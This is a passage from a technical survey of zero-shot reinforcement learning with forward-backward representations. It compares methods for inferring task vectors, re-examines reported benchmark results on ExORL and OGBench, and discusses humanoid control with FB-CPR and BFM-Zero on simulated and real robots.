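The last term is the policy's average reward. Maximizing it alone leaves out the first term on the right, which penalizes visits that differ from the training data. Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitation has a unique solution, whereas agents can exploit rewards derived from language. Exact matching does have a unique solution, but the shortcut may not. For the patrol, the log ratios are −0.58, 0.12 and 0.81, so the robot again settles in the workshop.

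### Why z can be wrong when the reward is right

The simplest cause is a small sample. In the corridor, one recorded state in nine is in the workshop. If the owner labels ten states at random, there is a 31% chance that none of them is in the workshop, in which case the robot never learns about the reward of 3 there. If only one recorded state in 10,000 has a reward, there is a 37% chance that even 10,000 random labels will not include it.

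Rupf and colleagues found that initial performance on a simulated running body improved quickly as they added labels drawn from the training data. An experiment by Tu and colleagues suggests that larger representations may need more labels. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach goals in a maze, they kept the number of labels fixed and increased the number of features from 50 to 500. The success rate with regression fell from 74.3% to 9.2%. A corrected z, described below, still gave 79.6%, so the network contained good policies that regression failed to find. The experiment does not show that having too few labels caused the drop, because extra features also change what the network learns.

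The labels can also come from the wrong distribution. The FB formula averages over ρ, the distribution of the training data. Suppose the corridor robot's owner takes 90% of the labels in the kitchen and 5% in each of the other rooms. The average is then z = (1.35, 0, 0.45), which corresponds to a reward of 2.03 for the kitchen and 1.35 for the workshop, instead of 1 and 3, so the robot goes to the kitchen. Regression avoids this error because it corrects for how often each room appears among the labels.

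But regression cannot remove the effect of the distribution when the reward lies outside the span of the features. Some error is then unavoidable, and it falls where labels are rare. Asadulaev and colleagues illustrate this with a point moving in a ring-shaped area. Most of their data came from near the inner edge, and the rewards formed a square, two circles or a cross. The standard FB formula reproduced these shapes only as smooth blurs. Their method recovered the shapes with the same representation, so the representation did contain the necessary information.

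Errors in the fitted reward do not always matter. Tu and colleagues prove that the loss in return is at most

‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖_∞

where ‖Δr‖_∞ is the largest error in the fitted reward and ‖ΔM‖₁ measures how much the policy's discounted visits differ from those of an optimal policy. If either factor is zero, nothing is lost. When the delivery robot's owner rewarded only x, the largest error was 0.645 and the visits differed by 2.9, counted over steps. The bound is therefore 1.87, much closer to the actual loss of 0.9 than the earlier bound of 12.9. However, calculating it requires the optimal policy, which the agent does not know.

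Finally, π_z may not be the best policy for φ·z even when z is right, because training has to fit all the policies at once. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues searched for better vectors using the fitted reward and the training data (*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). This improved performance by about 10–15% for two of the three representations they tested. Searching with the true reward helped more, so errors in both the reward fit and the pretraining had lowered performance.

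### Correcting z without new experience

Weighted regression is a simple correction that gives high rewards more influence. The version Tu and colleagues tested multiplies each term r(s)B(s) by e^{10r(s)} before averaging. On 45 tasks with the simulated human body, it raised the average score from 0.496 to 0.613, on a scale that compares returns with an expert's.

Their own method, BLS (for "beyond least squares"), starts from the regression result z₀ and minimizes

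log Σ_{s in G} e^{−φ(s)·z} + log Σ_{s in N} e^{φ(s)·z} + λ E[ (φ(s)·z − φ(s)·z₀)² ]

G contains the high-reward states and N the rest. The first term raises the lowest fitted rewards in G, the second lowers the highest ones in N, and the third keeps the fitted rewards close to the regression. Five hundred gradient steps take about a second. On OGBench, a benchmark of simulated mazes and object manipulation, BLS raised average success across five representations from 28.7% to 35.1%. It also improved results on 18 of 20 tasks with more frequent rewards, though generally by less. Starting from weighted regression, it brought the human body's score to 0.700.

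BLS relies on the assumption that states with high rewards should also have high fitted rewards, which Tu and colleagues present as an empirical observation. This assumption fails for the delivery robot whose owner rewards only x. The vector that makes the robot choose x is (−1, −2), which gives x a negative fitted reward and most of the alternatives even lower ones. BLS instead favors a positive weight on food, so the robot still takes A.

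Asadulaev and colleagues judge a candidate z by the states its policy would visit. Their method, ZOL, uses F and B to estimate how much more often the policy visits a recorded state than the data do:

weight(s) = (1 − γ) E[ F(s₀, a₀, z) ]·B(s)

where s₀ and a₀ are the policy's starting state and first action. In the corridor, "always right" from the hall gives the workshop a weight of 0.5 × 18 = 9. The estimated average reward is 1/9 × 9 × 3 = 3, which is correct. ZOL then adjusts z to increase this estimate, with penalties for extreme weights and for moving far from the first guess.

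Averaging weight times reward over the data gives (1 − γ) E[F(s₀, a₀, z)]·z_r, so apart from its average, the reward affects the result only through z_r. In this form, reweighting cannot recover anything lost in calculating z_r. It can only improve the policy on the fitted reward, and only because pretraining was imperfect. In practice, ZOL passes the weights through a nonlinear function that keeps them positive, which may preserve more information about the reward.

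ZOL raised FB's average return on 16 movement tasks from 592.5 to 627.2, about 6%. The paper reports 10.03% because it averages the percentage gains on each task, so large percentage gains on tasks with low returns count heavily.

Neither BLS nor ZOL trains a new policy or collects new experience, so it is reasonable to call them zero-shot in practice. However, each new task requires an optimization, which goes beyond the elementary computations in Touati and colleagues' definition of zero-shot.

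### Correcting z with a few episodes

Methods that act in the environment before settling on z are no longer zero-shot. Rupf and colleagues start without any labels and let the agent collect them. After each step, their method OpTI-BFM updates a regression estimate of the reward weights and a set C of weights that remain plausible. It then chooses

z = argmax_z max_{w in C} ψ(s, z)·w

This is the policy with the highest value under the most favorable plausible reward. Suppose the delivery robot knows only that each price lies between 0 and 1. The most favorable prices are (1, 1), so it fetches the mixed load. If that delivery earns 0.8, the two prices must add up to 1. The mixed load is then worth 0.72 from the starting point, while A or B could be worth 1, so the robot tries one of those. After two deliveries it knows both prices.

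On 12 tasks with three simulated bodies, OpTI-BFM needed at most five episodes (5,000 steps) to perform as well as regression on 50,000 labels. If the reward is a weighted sum of the d features and training was perfect, the total loss over n episodes grows at most roughly as d√n, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. If the reward is not such a sum, the bound gains a term proportional to n, and the agent may keep losing the same amount in every episode.

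Sikchi and colleagues begin with the usual z_r and use episodes to improve on it. Their first method, ReLA, trains a small network to predict the part of the value that the fitted reward misses, and then adjusts z to increase the corrected value. The second, LoLA, draws several vectors near its current guess, runs each policy from the same state for n steps, and compares

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^{n−1}r_n + γⁿ ψ(s_n, π_z(s_n), z)·z_r

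It moves the guess toward vectors that did better than the average of the others. Both methods search over a few hundred numbers, while retraining the whole policy would change millions.

In 20 episodes, LoLA improved returns by about 10% on simpler simulated bodies and about 40% on the simulated humanoid. ReLA's returns sometimes fell before they improved, and retraining the whole policy caused much larger drops. LoLA's advantage depends partly on resetting the simulator to any earlier state, which usually isn't possible with a physical robot.

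Tu and colleagues, who were promoting BLS as an alternative, reran these methods on OGBench with FB:

| Method | New episodes per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 40.8% |
| ZOL | 0 | 40.2% |
| BLS | 0 | 44.8% |
| ReLA | 20 | 38.8% |
| LoLA | 20 | 41.6% |

ZOL's own paper also reports only a small gain on this benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.47. ReLA and LoLA probably do poorly because rewards are rare. If every vector near the first guess earns nothing, the agent cannot tell which way to adjust its guess. The delivery robot has the same problem when only x has a reward, because (−1, −2) is far from the regression result.

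Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, object to the name "zero-shot" even for the standard method, because the agent needs a large labelled dataset before its first attempt. By the distinction that Touati and colleagues draw, this applies to labelled samples but not to an explicit reward function. Grigsby and colleagues combine a pretrained agent with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones from experience. Their agent, MetaBFM, trains its policy to maximize

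(1 − α) Q_SF + α Q_R

Q_SF is the value ψ·z, and Q_R is a learned value for a mixture of task rewards and an exploration bonus. A second setting, β, is the share of task rewards in this mixture. With α = β = 0, the agent follows z as usual. With α = β = 1, it follows what it learned from the training rewards. With α = 1 and β = 0, it explores. The agent also estimates the current dynamics from recent experience, so it can work with different bodies and environments.

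In one test, MetaBFM trained on 10,000 variations of a walking body and was rewarded only for walking. On new variations, following the learned rewards worked well for walking but failed for walking backward and crouching. Following z was noticeably worse at walking, but on the new tasks it kept improving well beyond the two episodes per trial used in training. On a simulated robot-arm benchmark, MetaBFM learned 45 manipulation tasks but failed on five new ones in both modes. In all 50 environments, it could still adapt to a simple reward for reaching a position, so inferring z from experience worked when the new goal required only familiar movements.

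## Measured performance and its dependence on data

Researchers usually test zero-shot agents by training them all on the same recorded data, so that no method benefits from exploring better. The agent first trains on this data without rewards. The experimenters then label a sample of the recorded states with a task's rewards, and the agent computes z from the labels and runs π_z. For reference, they also train an ordinary agent on the same data with the rewards included, to see how well an agent trained for that one task can perform with that data.

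Most of the published scores come from two collections of logs, ExORL and OGBench. Zheng and colleagues use both:

| | ExORL | OGBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | two-legged walker, cheetah, quadruped, robot arm (jaco) | four-legged robot in mazes, robot arm with cubes, drawers and windows |
| Source of the logs | an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states | a competent controller with added noise |
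| Training steps | 5 million | 1 million |
| Labelled steps per task | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Typical tasks | run, flip, jump | reach a place, rearrange objects |
| Score | total reward, at most 1,000 (250 for jaco) | percentage of successful attempts |

The ExORL logs contain varied but purposeless movement, and the tasks, except in jaco, reward almost every state to some degree. The OGBench logs contain purposeful movement, and each task requires reaching one particular outcome. A method can therefore do well on one collection and badly on the other.

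### Eleven methods on thirteen tasks

Touati and colleagues made the first systematic comparison, testing FB and ten versions of universal successor features, each with a different way of obtaining φ. The 13 tasks were four each for the walker, the cheetah and the quadruped, plus a maze with 20 goals. They repeated nearly every test on logs from three exploration methods, with ten random seeds. As a reference, they trained TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on the same logs with rewards.

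FB averaged 81% of TD3's score, and Laplacian features came second with 74%. FB reached 85% on the logs from RND, the novelty-seeking exploration method that produced the ExORL logs in the table. Only FB and Laplacian features did well across all environments and logs. Features that predict the next state or the action between two states worked well on the walker and the cheetah but failed in the maze, where weighted sums of coordinates cannot express the goals.

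Touati and colleagues averaged scores within each environment and then across the four environments, so the single maze task counted as much as four walker tasks combined. A method that matched TD3 in the other three environments but scored zero in the maze would have scored 75% overall. The gap between FB and some of its competitors therefore partly reflects a choice about how much weight to give to reaching goals.

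A score given as a percentage of TD3's is a poor measure of how good the behavior is. On one set of logs, TD3 itself did poorly on all the quadruped tasks, so a method could score a high percentage there and still control the quadruped badly. All the environments were deterministic, and Touati and colleagues warn that conclusions may differ in stochastic ones.

One proposed explanation for why features based on long-run visits did better than features based on a single step is that the next state in a physical simulation is almost the same as the current one. The matrix of one-step transition probabilities is therefore close to the identity, which no short list of features can reproduce. Differences between features become clearer over longer periods. Suppose the expected next value of one feature is 0.99 times its current value, and that of another is 0.9 times. After one step, the two factors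 differ by only 10%. With γ = 0.98, the discounted sums from the next step onward are 33.2 and 7.6 times the current values, so the first factor is more than four times the second. Training a network with few dimensions on long-run visits therefore favors keeping the slowly changing feature.

### Later comparisons

*TD-JEPA* extended the tests to 65 tasks on 13 datasets from ExORL and OGBench. It reports that its method matches or outperforms the best earlier ones, with the clearest advantage when the agent sees only camera images. The method trains one encoder for what the policy has to perceive and another for what rewards depend on, and the paper reports that keeping them separate helps. This is plausible for images, where the details needed to control a leg differ from those that identify a goal.

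*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* compared its method, RLDP, with FB and the proto successor measure on 16 ExORL tasks. RLDP learns its features by predicting the next few states. The published scores average 586 for RLDP, 580 for the proto successor measure and 576 for FB. These averages are practically equal, but the results differ widely between bodies. FB scored 764 on the walker, against 624 for RLDP, while RLDP scored higher than FB on the cheetah, the quadruped and a point that moves around a plane. This supports the paper's claim that a simple loss can be competitive, but doesn't establish that RLDP is better.

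Zheng and colleagues compared one-step FB, which predicts only the visits of the policy that collected the data, with FB and several feature-based methods in ten domains. Their summary table includes these scores:

| Domain | ICVF | HILP | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| cheetah | 187 | 116 | 271 | 378 |
| quadruped | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
| jaco | 23 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
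| large maze | 23 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| maze with teleporters | 29 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| one cube | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| cube, drawer and window | 8 | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| one cube, from images | – | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| cube, drawer and window, from images | – | 4 | 13 | 16 |

ICVF learns features from the values of reaching one state while the agent pursues another. The paper reports that one-step FB is best or near best in six domains, but its summary table shows only five that meet the paper's own criterion of a score within 95% of the highest: the cheetah, the quadruped, jaco and the two image-based tasks. ICVF leads on the walker and in the maze with teleporters, and HILP leads in the large maze and on both manipulation tasks without images.

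Zheng and colleagues suggest that goal tasks are hard for one-step FB because a reward at a single goal reduces z to a single value of B. HILP and ICVF train explicitly on how to get from one state to another. Even the best methods fail most of the time. On moving one cube, HILP has the highest success rate at 30%, while FB succeeds 2% of the time.

### 24% or 40%?

Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement in zero-shot performance of 24% in their abstract, but in their results section they report that one-step FB outperforms FB by a factor of 1.4, or 40%. Dividing the two scores in each of the ten rows and averaging the ratios gives 1.43, consistent with the 1.4. The median ratio is 1.28 and the geometric mean is 1.34, so the 24% must come from some other calculation.

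An average of ratios gives a lot of weight to rows with low starting scores. On jaco, an increase from 10 to 22 out of a possible 250 counts as a factor of 2.2. On one cube, an increase from 2% to 3% counts as a factor of 1.5. The quadruped has the largest ratio, 2.6. Without the quadruped and jaco, the average ratio over the other eight domains is 1.18.

One-step FB clearly did better in three domains: the cheetah, the quadruped and jaco. In the other seven, the two methods were hard to tell apart, because the gap between them was never larger than the standard deviation across random seeds of the more variable one. The result is still notable because one-step FB gives up the guarantee of an optimal policy.

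Zheng and colleagues also trained the zero-shot policies further with rewards, on one quadruped task and one manipulation task. Starting from one-step FB's policy was about 40% more sample-efficient than starting from FB's, and 2.25 times as sample-efficient as training from scratch. By the end, the pretrained agents performed about as well as the one trained from scratch.

### Why rankings change between papers

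The same method can score very differently in two papers, even on the same tasks with the same kind of logs. These are the average returns for three ExORL bodies:

| Body | FB in Zheng and colleagues | One-step FB in Zheng and colleagues | FB in the RLDP paper | RLDP in the RLDP paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker | 400 | 379 | 764 | 624 |
| cheetah | 271 | 378 | 377 | 436 |
| quadruped | 246 | 645 | 554 | 613 |

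When one-step FB is compared with the RLDP paper's version of FB, its lead on the cheetah disappears, its lead on the quadruped shrinks from 399 points to 91, and it scores half as much as FB on the walker. Comparing results across papers is not entirely fair, but it shows that the choice of FB implementation can matter more than the difference between the methods.

The two implementations differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues used 50 dimensions and a million training steps. The RLDP paper used 512 dimensions and trained for longer. RLDP itself was trained for two million steps on the features and three million on the policy. Neither paper isolates the effect of these choices on FB. Zheng and colleagues gave FB and one-step FB the same 50 dimensions on these bodies, so their result may be specific to small representations, where FB has to fit many policies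 and one-step FB has to fit only one.

Baseline results also vary between papers. Touati and colleagues found that random features worked surprisingly well on the quadruped, but in the RLDP paper, features from an untrained network scored an average of 171 there, less than a third of the learned features' score.

TD-JEPA's ranking also depends on who runs it. In Zheng and colleagues' implementation, it scored 316 on the walker, below FB's 400. On the single-cube task, it reached 8%, better than FB but far behind HILP. Researchers generally know their own method better than a competitor's and have more reason to keep tuning it.

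Zheng and colleagues tuned the methods separately for each domain. FB and one-step FB had three settings to adjust, with up to 60 combinations, while HILP had two, with six combinations. This favors the first two methods over HILP, though not over each other. Choosing the best settings also requires scores on some tasks, which in turn require rewards. An engineer who does not know the future tasks cannot tune this way, so published results probably overstate what a first attempt in a new environment would achieve.

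### Actions that the data never show

An agent that learns from logs can't try an action to find out what it does. This is a problem for most of these methods because their training targets depend on the action π_z would take next, which may not appear in the logs.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner pays 1 per kilogram of food and nothing for tools. The logs contain A, B and M at the start, but only x in the depot. The robot has correct values for A (1) and x (0.9), but the network has to extrapolate a value for y, which delivers only tools and is worth 0. If its estimate is 1.5, the robot takes y to be the best action in the depot and raises the value of M to 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. It then chooses the depot over A, takes y and earns nothing. A robot that learned by acting would discover the mistake on its first visit, but one with fixed logs can train forever without correcting it because the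 logs contain no record of y.

If the guess had been too low, the robot would have ignored y. Taking the maximum selects the guesses that are too high, which causes overestimation even when errors are zero on average. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 in every state, and their estimated values have independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 0.15 on average. Each Bellman update passes this excess back to the previous state and adds a new one. With γ = 0.98, the estimated values can rise to about 7.5 while the true values remain 0.

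Agents with a family of policies are especially vulnerable to errors in F for actions missing from the data. Such an error makes an action look too good for some vectors z and too bad for the opposite ones, so almost any error misleads some policy in the family. In FB, the same targets also train B, so wrong guesses about actions can distort the features used to describe tasks. The RLDP paper gives this distortion as its reason for learning features without any policy.

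The RLDP paper's bound on lost return includes a factor for how much the learned and optimal policies' distributions over states and actions differ from that of the logs. If either policy uses a state-action pair that the logs do not cover, the bound does not apply, however small the prediction error is on the logged data.

### Staying close to the recorded actions

A common remedy is to reward the policy for choosing recorded actions. In the version that Zheng and colleagues use, the policy maximizes

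F(s, a, z)·z + λ log π(a_data | s, z)

where a is the action the policy chooses, a_data is the action in the log and λ sets the strength of the imitation. In the depot, the logs always contain x. If the robot takes x with probability p and y otherwise, it maximizes 0.9p + 1.5(1 − p) + λ log p, which gives p = λ/0.6. With λ = 0.3, it takes x half of the time, and with λ = 0.6 or more, it always does.

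How much imitation helps depends on the policy that collected the data. Zheng and colleagues used some imitation in every domain of OGBench, where a competent controller collected the data. On ExORL, they used none for FB or one-step FB. In a separate test on the walker and the cheetah, removing imitation raised one-step FB's returns by a factor of about 1.6 on average. The recorded actions there come from an exploration policy that was not trained to run or flip, so copying them interferes with the task.

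One-step FB avoids part of the problem because its training targets use the next action from the logs. However, the final policy still picks the action with the highest predicted value, and the prediction for an action not in the logs is a guess. This may be why one-step FB also needed imitation on OGBench.

Conservative methods, which come from research on single tasks, instead lower the predicted values of unrecorded actions during training. If this brings y below 0.9, the robot takes x in the depot, and the value of M falls back to 0.81. The robot then correctly chooses A at the start. However, this approach also makes the robot ignore good actions that are missing from the logs. If both goods have a reward of 1, the mixed load u is worth 1.6 in the depot, but a robot that has only records of x would choose x, which is worth 0.9. The robot cannot use the logs to distinguish these two cases.

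### Narrow and aimless logs

The RLDP paper tested narrow data with D4RL, an older collection of logs from simulated running and hopping bodies. For each of three bodies, it used one set of logs from a partly trained agent and another that mixed such logs with an expert's. All methods used an imitation term so that the comparison would mainly concern the features. Over ten random seeds, RLDP had the highest score on five of the six datasets. In a further test, learning features with Bellman updates lowered performance, which supports the explanation based on unrecorded actions.

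The D4RL test is limited because each dataset has only one reward, the one its data-collecting agents were trained on. The methods did not use that reward during pretraining, but the logs already contained behavior directed at it, so imitation alone would have earned some reward. The test therefore measures how well features work when learned from narrow data, but not whether an agent trained on such data can perform a different task. A log of a robot running forward contains little information about how to run backward, and changing the loss cannot add it.

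Zheng and colleagues varied the logs for two mazes. FB and one-step FB performed about as well as before, and sometimes better, when the logs covered the low-reward regions less well. Both got worse when the logs came from highly suboptimal wandering. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that such wandering adds noise to the calculation of z. One-step FB may also have suffered because one greedy step on the values of a wandering policy may not produce a direct route, but that doesn't explain the drop in FB, which is not limited to one step.

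Results on ExORL are good even though its logs also come from exploration, probably because the tasks differ. When a task gives a graded reward for speed or posture, even random movement produces labels that distinguish better states from worse ones. But if the reward depends only on reaching a place in a maze, most of a wandering robot's labels contain almost no information about where to go. The quality of a dataset therefore depends on the rewards that people later specify.

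### Hidden state

The standard tests give the agent nearly all the information it needs about its situation, even when it sees only images. Zheng and colleagues gave agents three consecutive frames, which reveal movement, and OGBench's visual maze has colored floors and walls so that a robot with a local view can work out where it is.

Without such help, the agent can fail in two ways. Suppose the corridor robot cannot distinguish the kitchen from the workshop because both look like "end room". The owner labels the kitchen with a reward of 1 and the workshop with a reward of 3, and as before, 4/9 of the recorded states are in the kitchen and 1/9 in the workshop. B has to be the same for both rooms, so the fitted reward for each is the weighted average of the labels, 1.4, and no z can represent a preference for the workshop.

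F is also wrong. If the robot tried both actions equally often in each room, going left from an end room kept it in an end room in four out of five records, because most of those records come from the kitchen. The robot therefore learns to go left in end rooms, but in the workshop this takes it back to the hall. More logs of the same kind would only make it more certain of these averages.

Memory can correct both errors. A robot that has a record of going right from the hall can infer that it is in the workshop. A network can summarize recent observations and actions. The summary must be an input to B as well as to F and the policy, because otherwise the robot could identify its location but could not represent what its owner wants.

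### Changed dynamics

Logs can also mix several versions of an environment. Suppose half of the corridor robot's records of going right from the hall come from a building where the door to the workshop works, and half from one where it is jammed and the robot stays in the hall. Because the logs don't record the building, the two doors look to the robot like a single door that opens half of the time.

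With γ = 0.5 and rewards (1, 0, 3), going right from the hall is worth 6 if the door works, and going left is worth 2. In the mixed data, the value V of going right satisfies V = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.5 × V, so V = 4. The robot therefore goes right in both buildings. Where the door is jammed, it keeps pushing forever, because after each failure it still predicts an even chance of success on the next attempt. It earns nothing, when it could have earned 2 in the kitchen.

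The robot needs an input that identifies the building. More data or training would not fix the problem without one, because 4 is the correct value for a door that really opens at random. One failed attempt would be enough to identify the building if the network could use recent transitions to estimate the dynamics. Grigsby and colleagues' agent does this, and Nikulski and colleagues' robust successor features take a description of the dynamics as a second set of weights. Both methods would still fail at first in a building whose doors malfunction in a way that no log contains, because recognizing the current dynamics only helps if the agent has learned what to do in them.

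## Zero-shot control of humanoid bodies

Most sequences of motor commands make a humanoid body fall over. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used a simulated body with 23 joints, which the agent controls by sending 69 numbers 30 times a second. They first let a plain FB agent collect its own experience. It learned to get roughly upright but could not stay standing. It earned about 10% as much reward as separately trained agents and reached none of the test poses.

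The FB loss does not favor useful behavior over useless behavior. The agent explored by adding random noise to each command, which almost never produces a step, so F and B had no walking data to learn from. Rewarding variety did not help either. METRA, a method that trains an agent to behave in ways as different from each other as possible, learned to fall down and lie still in many different positions, which scored well on its measure of diversity. It began to move around only when the experimenters restricted this measure to the velocity of the pelvis.

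Good data can replace exploration. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) notes that a variant of FB by Cetin and colleagues performed stably on a simulated humanoid, but its data came from near-optimal trajectories, which require someone to have already solved the control problem.

### Learning from human motion

Tirinzoni and colleagues instead used motion capture, which records how people's bodies move but not what their muscles do. Their 8,902 training clips last 29 hours in total and have no labels. Their method, FB-CPR (the last three letters stand for conditional policy regularization), adds a reward for human-like movement to FB training:

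1. Average B over eight consecutive frames of a clip to get a task vector z, as for any demonstration.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a pair of a state and a z comes from the clips and not from the agent's own runs.
3. Give the agent a style reward of log(D/(1 − D)) at each step. This is 1.39 if D is 0.8, zero if D is 0.5 and −1.39 if D is 0.2.
4. Learn the long-run value Q_D of the style reward, and train the policy to maximize F(s, a, z)·z + αQ_D(s, a, z), where α sets the strength of the style reward.

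The discriminator needs z as an input because otherwise it would reward a walking pose even when z stands for sitting down. Without this input, the agent tracked motions less accurately, though it did about as well on reward tasks. Dropping the term F·z from the policy's objective worsened both tracking and reward performance, so the agent was doing more than imitating.

The agent trained on 30 million steps of its own experience, or about 280 hours of movement. Four in five episodes started from a pose in the clips and the rest from a fall, so the agent experienced mid-stride poses long before it could walk. An offline version of FB trained on all 30 million recorded steps performed substantially worse, so the experience alone was not sufficient.

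### Comparison with specialists

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested their behavioral foundation model, Meta Motivo, on 45 reward functions, 50 poses to reach and 990 unseen motion clips to follow. For comparison, they trained a separate TD3 agent for each reward and pose, and used PHC, a motion-tracking method, on each clip. They also tested methods that train one agent for many tasks, including ASE, which combines motion data with a search for varied skills, and Goal-TD3, which learns to reach any given body state.

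| Task | FB-CPR | Separate agent per task | Best other multi-task agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards (average return, at most 300) | 152 | 250 (TD3) | 106 (ASE) |
| Poses reached | 48% | 98% (TD3) | 44% (Goal-TD3) |
| Unseen clips followed throughout | 83% | 94% (PHC) | 91% (Goal-TD3) |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report that FB-CPR achieves 73.4% of the specialists' performance overall. That figure averages seven relative scores, four of which measure tracking, where FB-CPR does best. If rewards, poses and tracking count equally, the average is about 68%.

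FB-CPR's performance also varied widely between tasks. It earned 89% of TD3's return for standing and 87% for ordinary locomotion, but only 40% for rotating, 38% for jumping and 16% for a handstand. By the success criterion, it never reached any of the lying or sitting poses, although TD3 always did. A larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, raised the relative score on rewards from 61% to 72% and the share of poses reached from 48% to 66%.

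A planner with access to the exact simulator earned more reward than the smaller FB-CPR model, 178.5 against 152. But the planner needed at least half an hour to compute a ten-second episode, while FB-CPR took 12 seconds to label states, infer z and run the policy.

Fifty people watched pairs of videos of FB-CPR and TD3. On the reward tasks, they judged FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. On the poses, the figures were 69% and 6%. The raters thought the two agents solved the reward tasks about equally often, even though TD3 earned much more reward. A written reward often leaves out part of what its author wants, so FB-CPR's more human-like movement is a real advantage. However, TD3 had no motion data, so the ratings reflect what that data contributed. A specialist trained with the same data might look just as natural.

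### Moving to a real robot

A physical robot cannot observe everything available in simulation, and its body never matches the simulated one exactly. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. It used 40 long motion recordings, about 2.4 hours in total, for training in simulation, and made four main additions to FB-CPR.

The first is domain randomization, in which the simulator varied the masses of body parts by up to 5%, shifted the center of mass by up to 2 cm, changed the friction, pushed the robot and added noise to its sensors. A policy that works across all these versions is more likely to work on the real robot.

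The second is privileged information during training. F, B and the other value networks received the full simulated state, including heights and velocities that the robot cannot measure directly, while the policy received only what the robot's own sensors provide. The robot does not need the privileged inputs after training because it runs only the policy.

The policy also received the observations and actions from the last four steps, which can reveal a slippery floor.

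Finally, Li and colleagues added penalties for approaching joint limits, abrupt commands, contact between body parts, tilted feet, rolled ankles and slipping. The policy maximizes

F·z + λ_D Q_D + λ_R Q_R

where Q_R is the value of the penalties and the two λ are fixed weights. Without the penalties, scores in simulation hardly changed and sometimes improved, but the real robot became highly unstable. Simulated scores alone would have given the designers no reason to include them.

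In simulation, BFM-Zero did 2.5% worse at tracking, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse on rewards than a version that had full information and was trained and tested without randomization. These gaps reflect both a harder test and a less informed policy. Li and colleagues suspect that part of the drop on rewards came from inferring z, because for the task of standing still, a few random samples of states produced policies that did very badly.

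### Tests on the robot

With one trained model, the real G1 followed dances, walks and fighting moves, and resumed a motion after falling. It moved through sequences of target poses and settled near a target even when the exact pose was impossible. It also responded to rewards for walking velocity, wrist height and pelvis height, and to sums of these rewards, which could make it walk backward with raised arms. Most of these tests were demonstrations without success rates, so they do not show how often the robot fails.

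The exception is tracking, which Li and colleagues measured on six motions. The average error was 1.14 on the robot and 0.80 in the randomized simulation, an increase of 42%. Each error is the length of a vector of 29 joint errors in radians. Li and colleagues divide the difference by 29 and describe it as only 0.0117 radians per joint. But if all joints were equally far off, the length would be √29 times the error of one joint, so each joint would be off by about 12 degrees on the robot and 9 degrees in simulation. The robot's random starting pose probably caused some of this gap.

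When someone kicked or shoved the robot, it took steps to regain its balance, and when someone pulled it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its earlier pose. Its z stayed the same during these recoveries. The agent had practiced recovering from pushes and falls in training.

Li and colleagues also fixed a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the usual z, the robot hit its surroundings within 5 seconds. They then searched for a better z by repeatedly sampling vectors and keeping the best ones, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds with the z they found. For a leap on a surface with different friction, a similar search over a sequence of vectors reduced the tracking error by about 29%. Neither search changed the network, but the trials took place in a simulator, so the method needs one that reflects the new conditions.

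### What the designers decide in advance

FB-CPR and BFM-Zero train without task rewards, but the style reward and the penalties still influence the policy for every z. Touati and Ollivier's theorem requires π_z to maximize F·z alone, so it no longer applies. Even with an exact F and B, the resulting policy might not be optimal for a given task reward.

Suppose a robot's owner rewards speed in any direction. A sideways gallop has a task value of 10 and a style value of −15, while running forward has a task value of 9 and a style value of 5. With the style value weighted by α = 0.1, the totals are 8.5 and 9.5, so the robot runs forward. When Tirinzoni and colleagues rewarded speed without specifying a direction, their agent also ran forward, probably because most of the running in the clips is forward.

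The owner can get the gallop by rewarding only sideways movement. If forward running then earns 0 reward for the task, the total is 8.5 for the gallop and 0.5 for forward running. Making the original reward ten times larger would not help, because these agents train with task vectors of a fixed length. The designers' choice of α sets how much task reward the robot gives up to look human.

Some preferences cannot affect the robot's behavior. Many of the 45 test rewards include a penalty for forceful commands, but B describes only the state of the body, so z cannot represent the penalty. Tirinzoni and colleagues rely entirely on pretraining to prevent violent movements. Similarly, an owner who wants a G1 to slide its feet across ice cannot switch off BFM-Zero's penalty for slipping.

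Li and colleagues also found that training on 6.5 hours of clips from a different collection gave lower returns than training on the original 2.4 hours. They suspect that the original recordings are closer to most of their test rewards. Inferring z from states in the recordings gave better policies for walking in different directions, while inferring it from the agent's own experience gave better policies for turning and crouching.

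Li and colleagues ran the robot's policies for 1,000 random task vectors, and most of the resulting movements differed considerably from even the closest recorded clip, so the robot does more than copy its recordings. This does not show that the movements are useful, and Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that FB-CPR performs poorly on tasks far from its motion data, such as moving along the ground.

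Adding inputs can extend the range. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an FB-based controller for the G1 a depth camera and trained it on stairs, slopes and obstacles. They found that z preserved the style of a movement but not its exact course, so the robot drifted off its heading or stepped in place in front of obstacles. They therefore added separate instructions for heading and velocity, each with its own fixed reward in training. On unseen motions in simulation, the average heading error was 6.7 degrees with both instructions and 14.6 degrees without the heading instruction.

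Wang and colleagues withheld the terrain from B so that a reward for walking gives the same z on stairs as on flat ground. The policy still receives the terrain as input, so the robot adjusts its steps on stairs. The drawback is that no reward can specify stopping beside a box, even though the robot can see the box and step over it.

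## In what sense these agents are goal-directed

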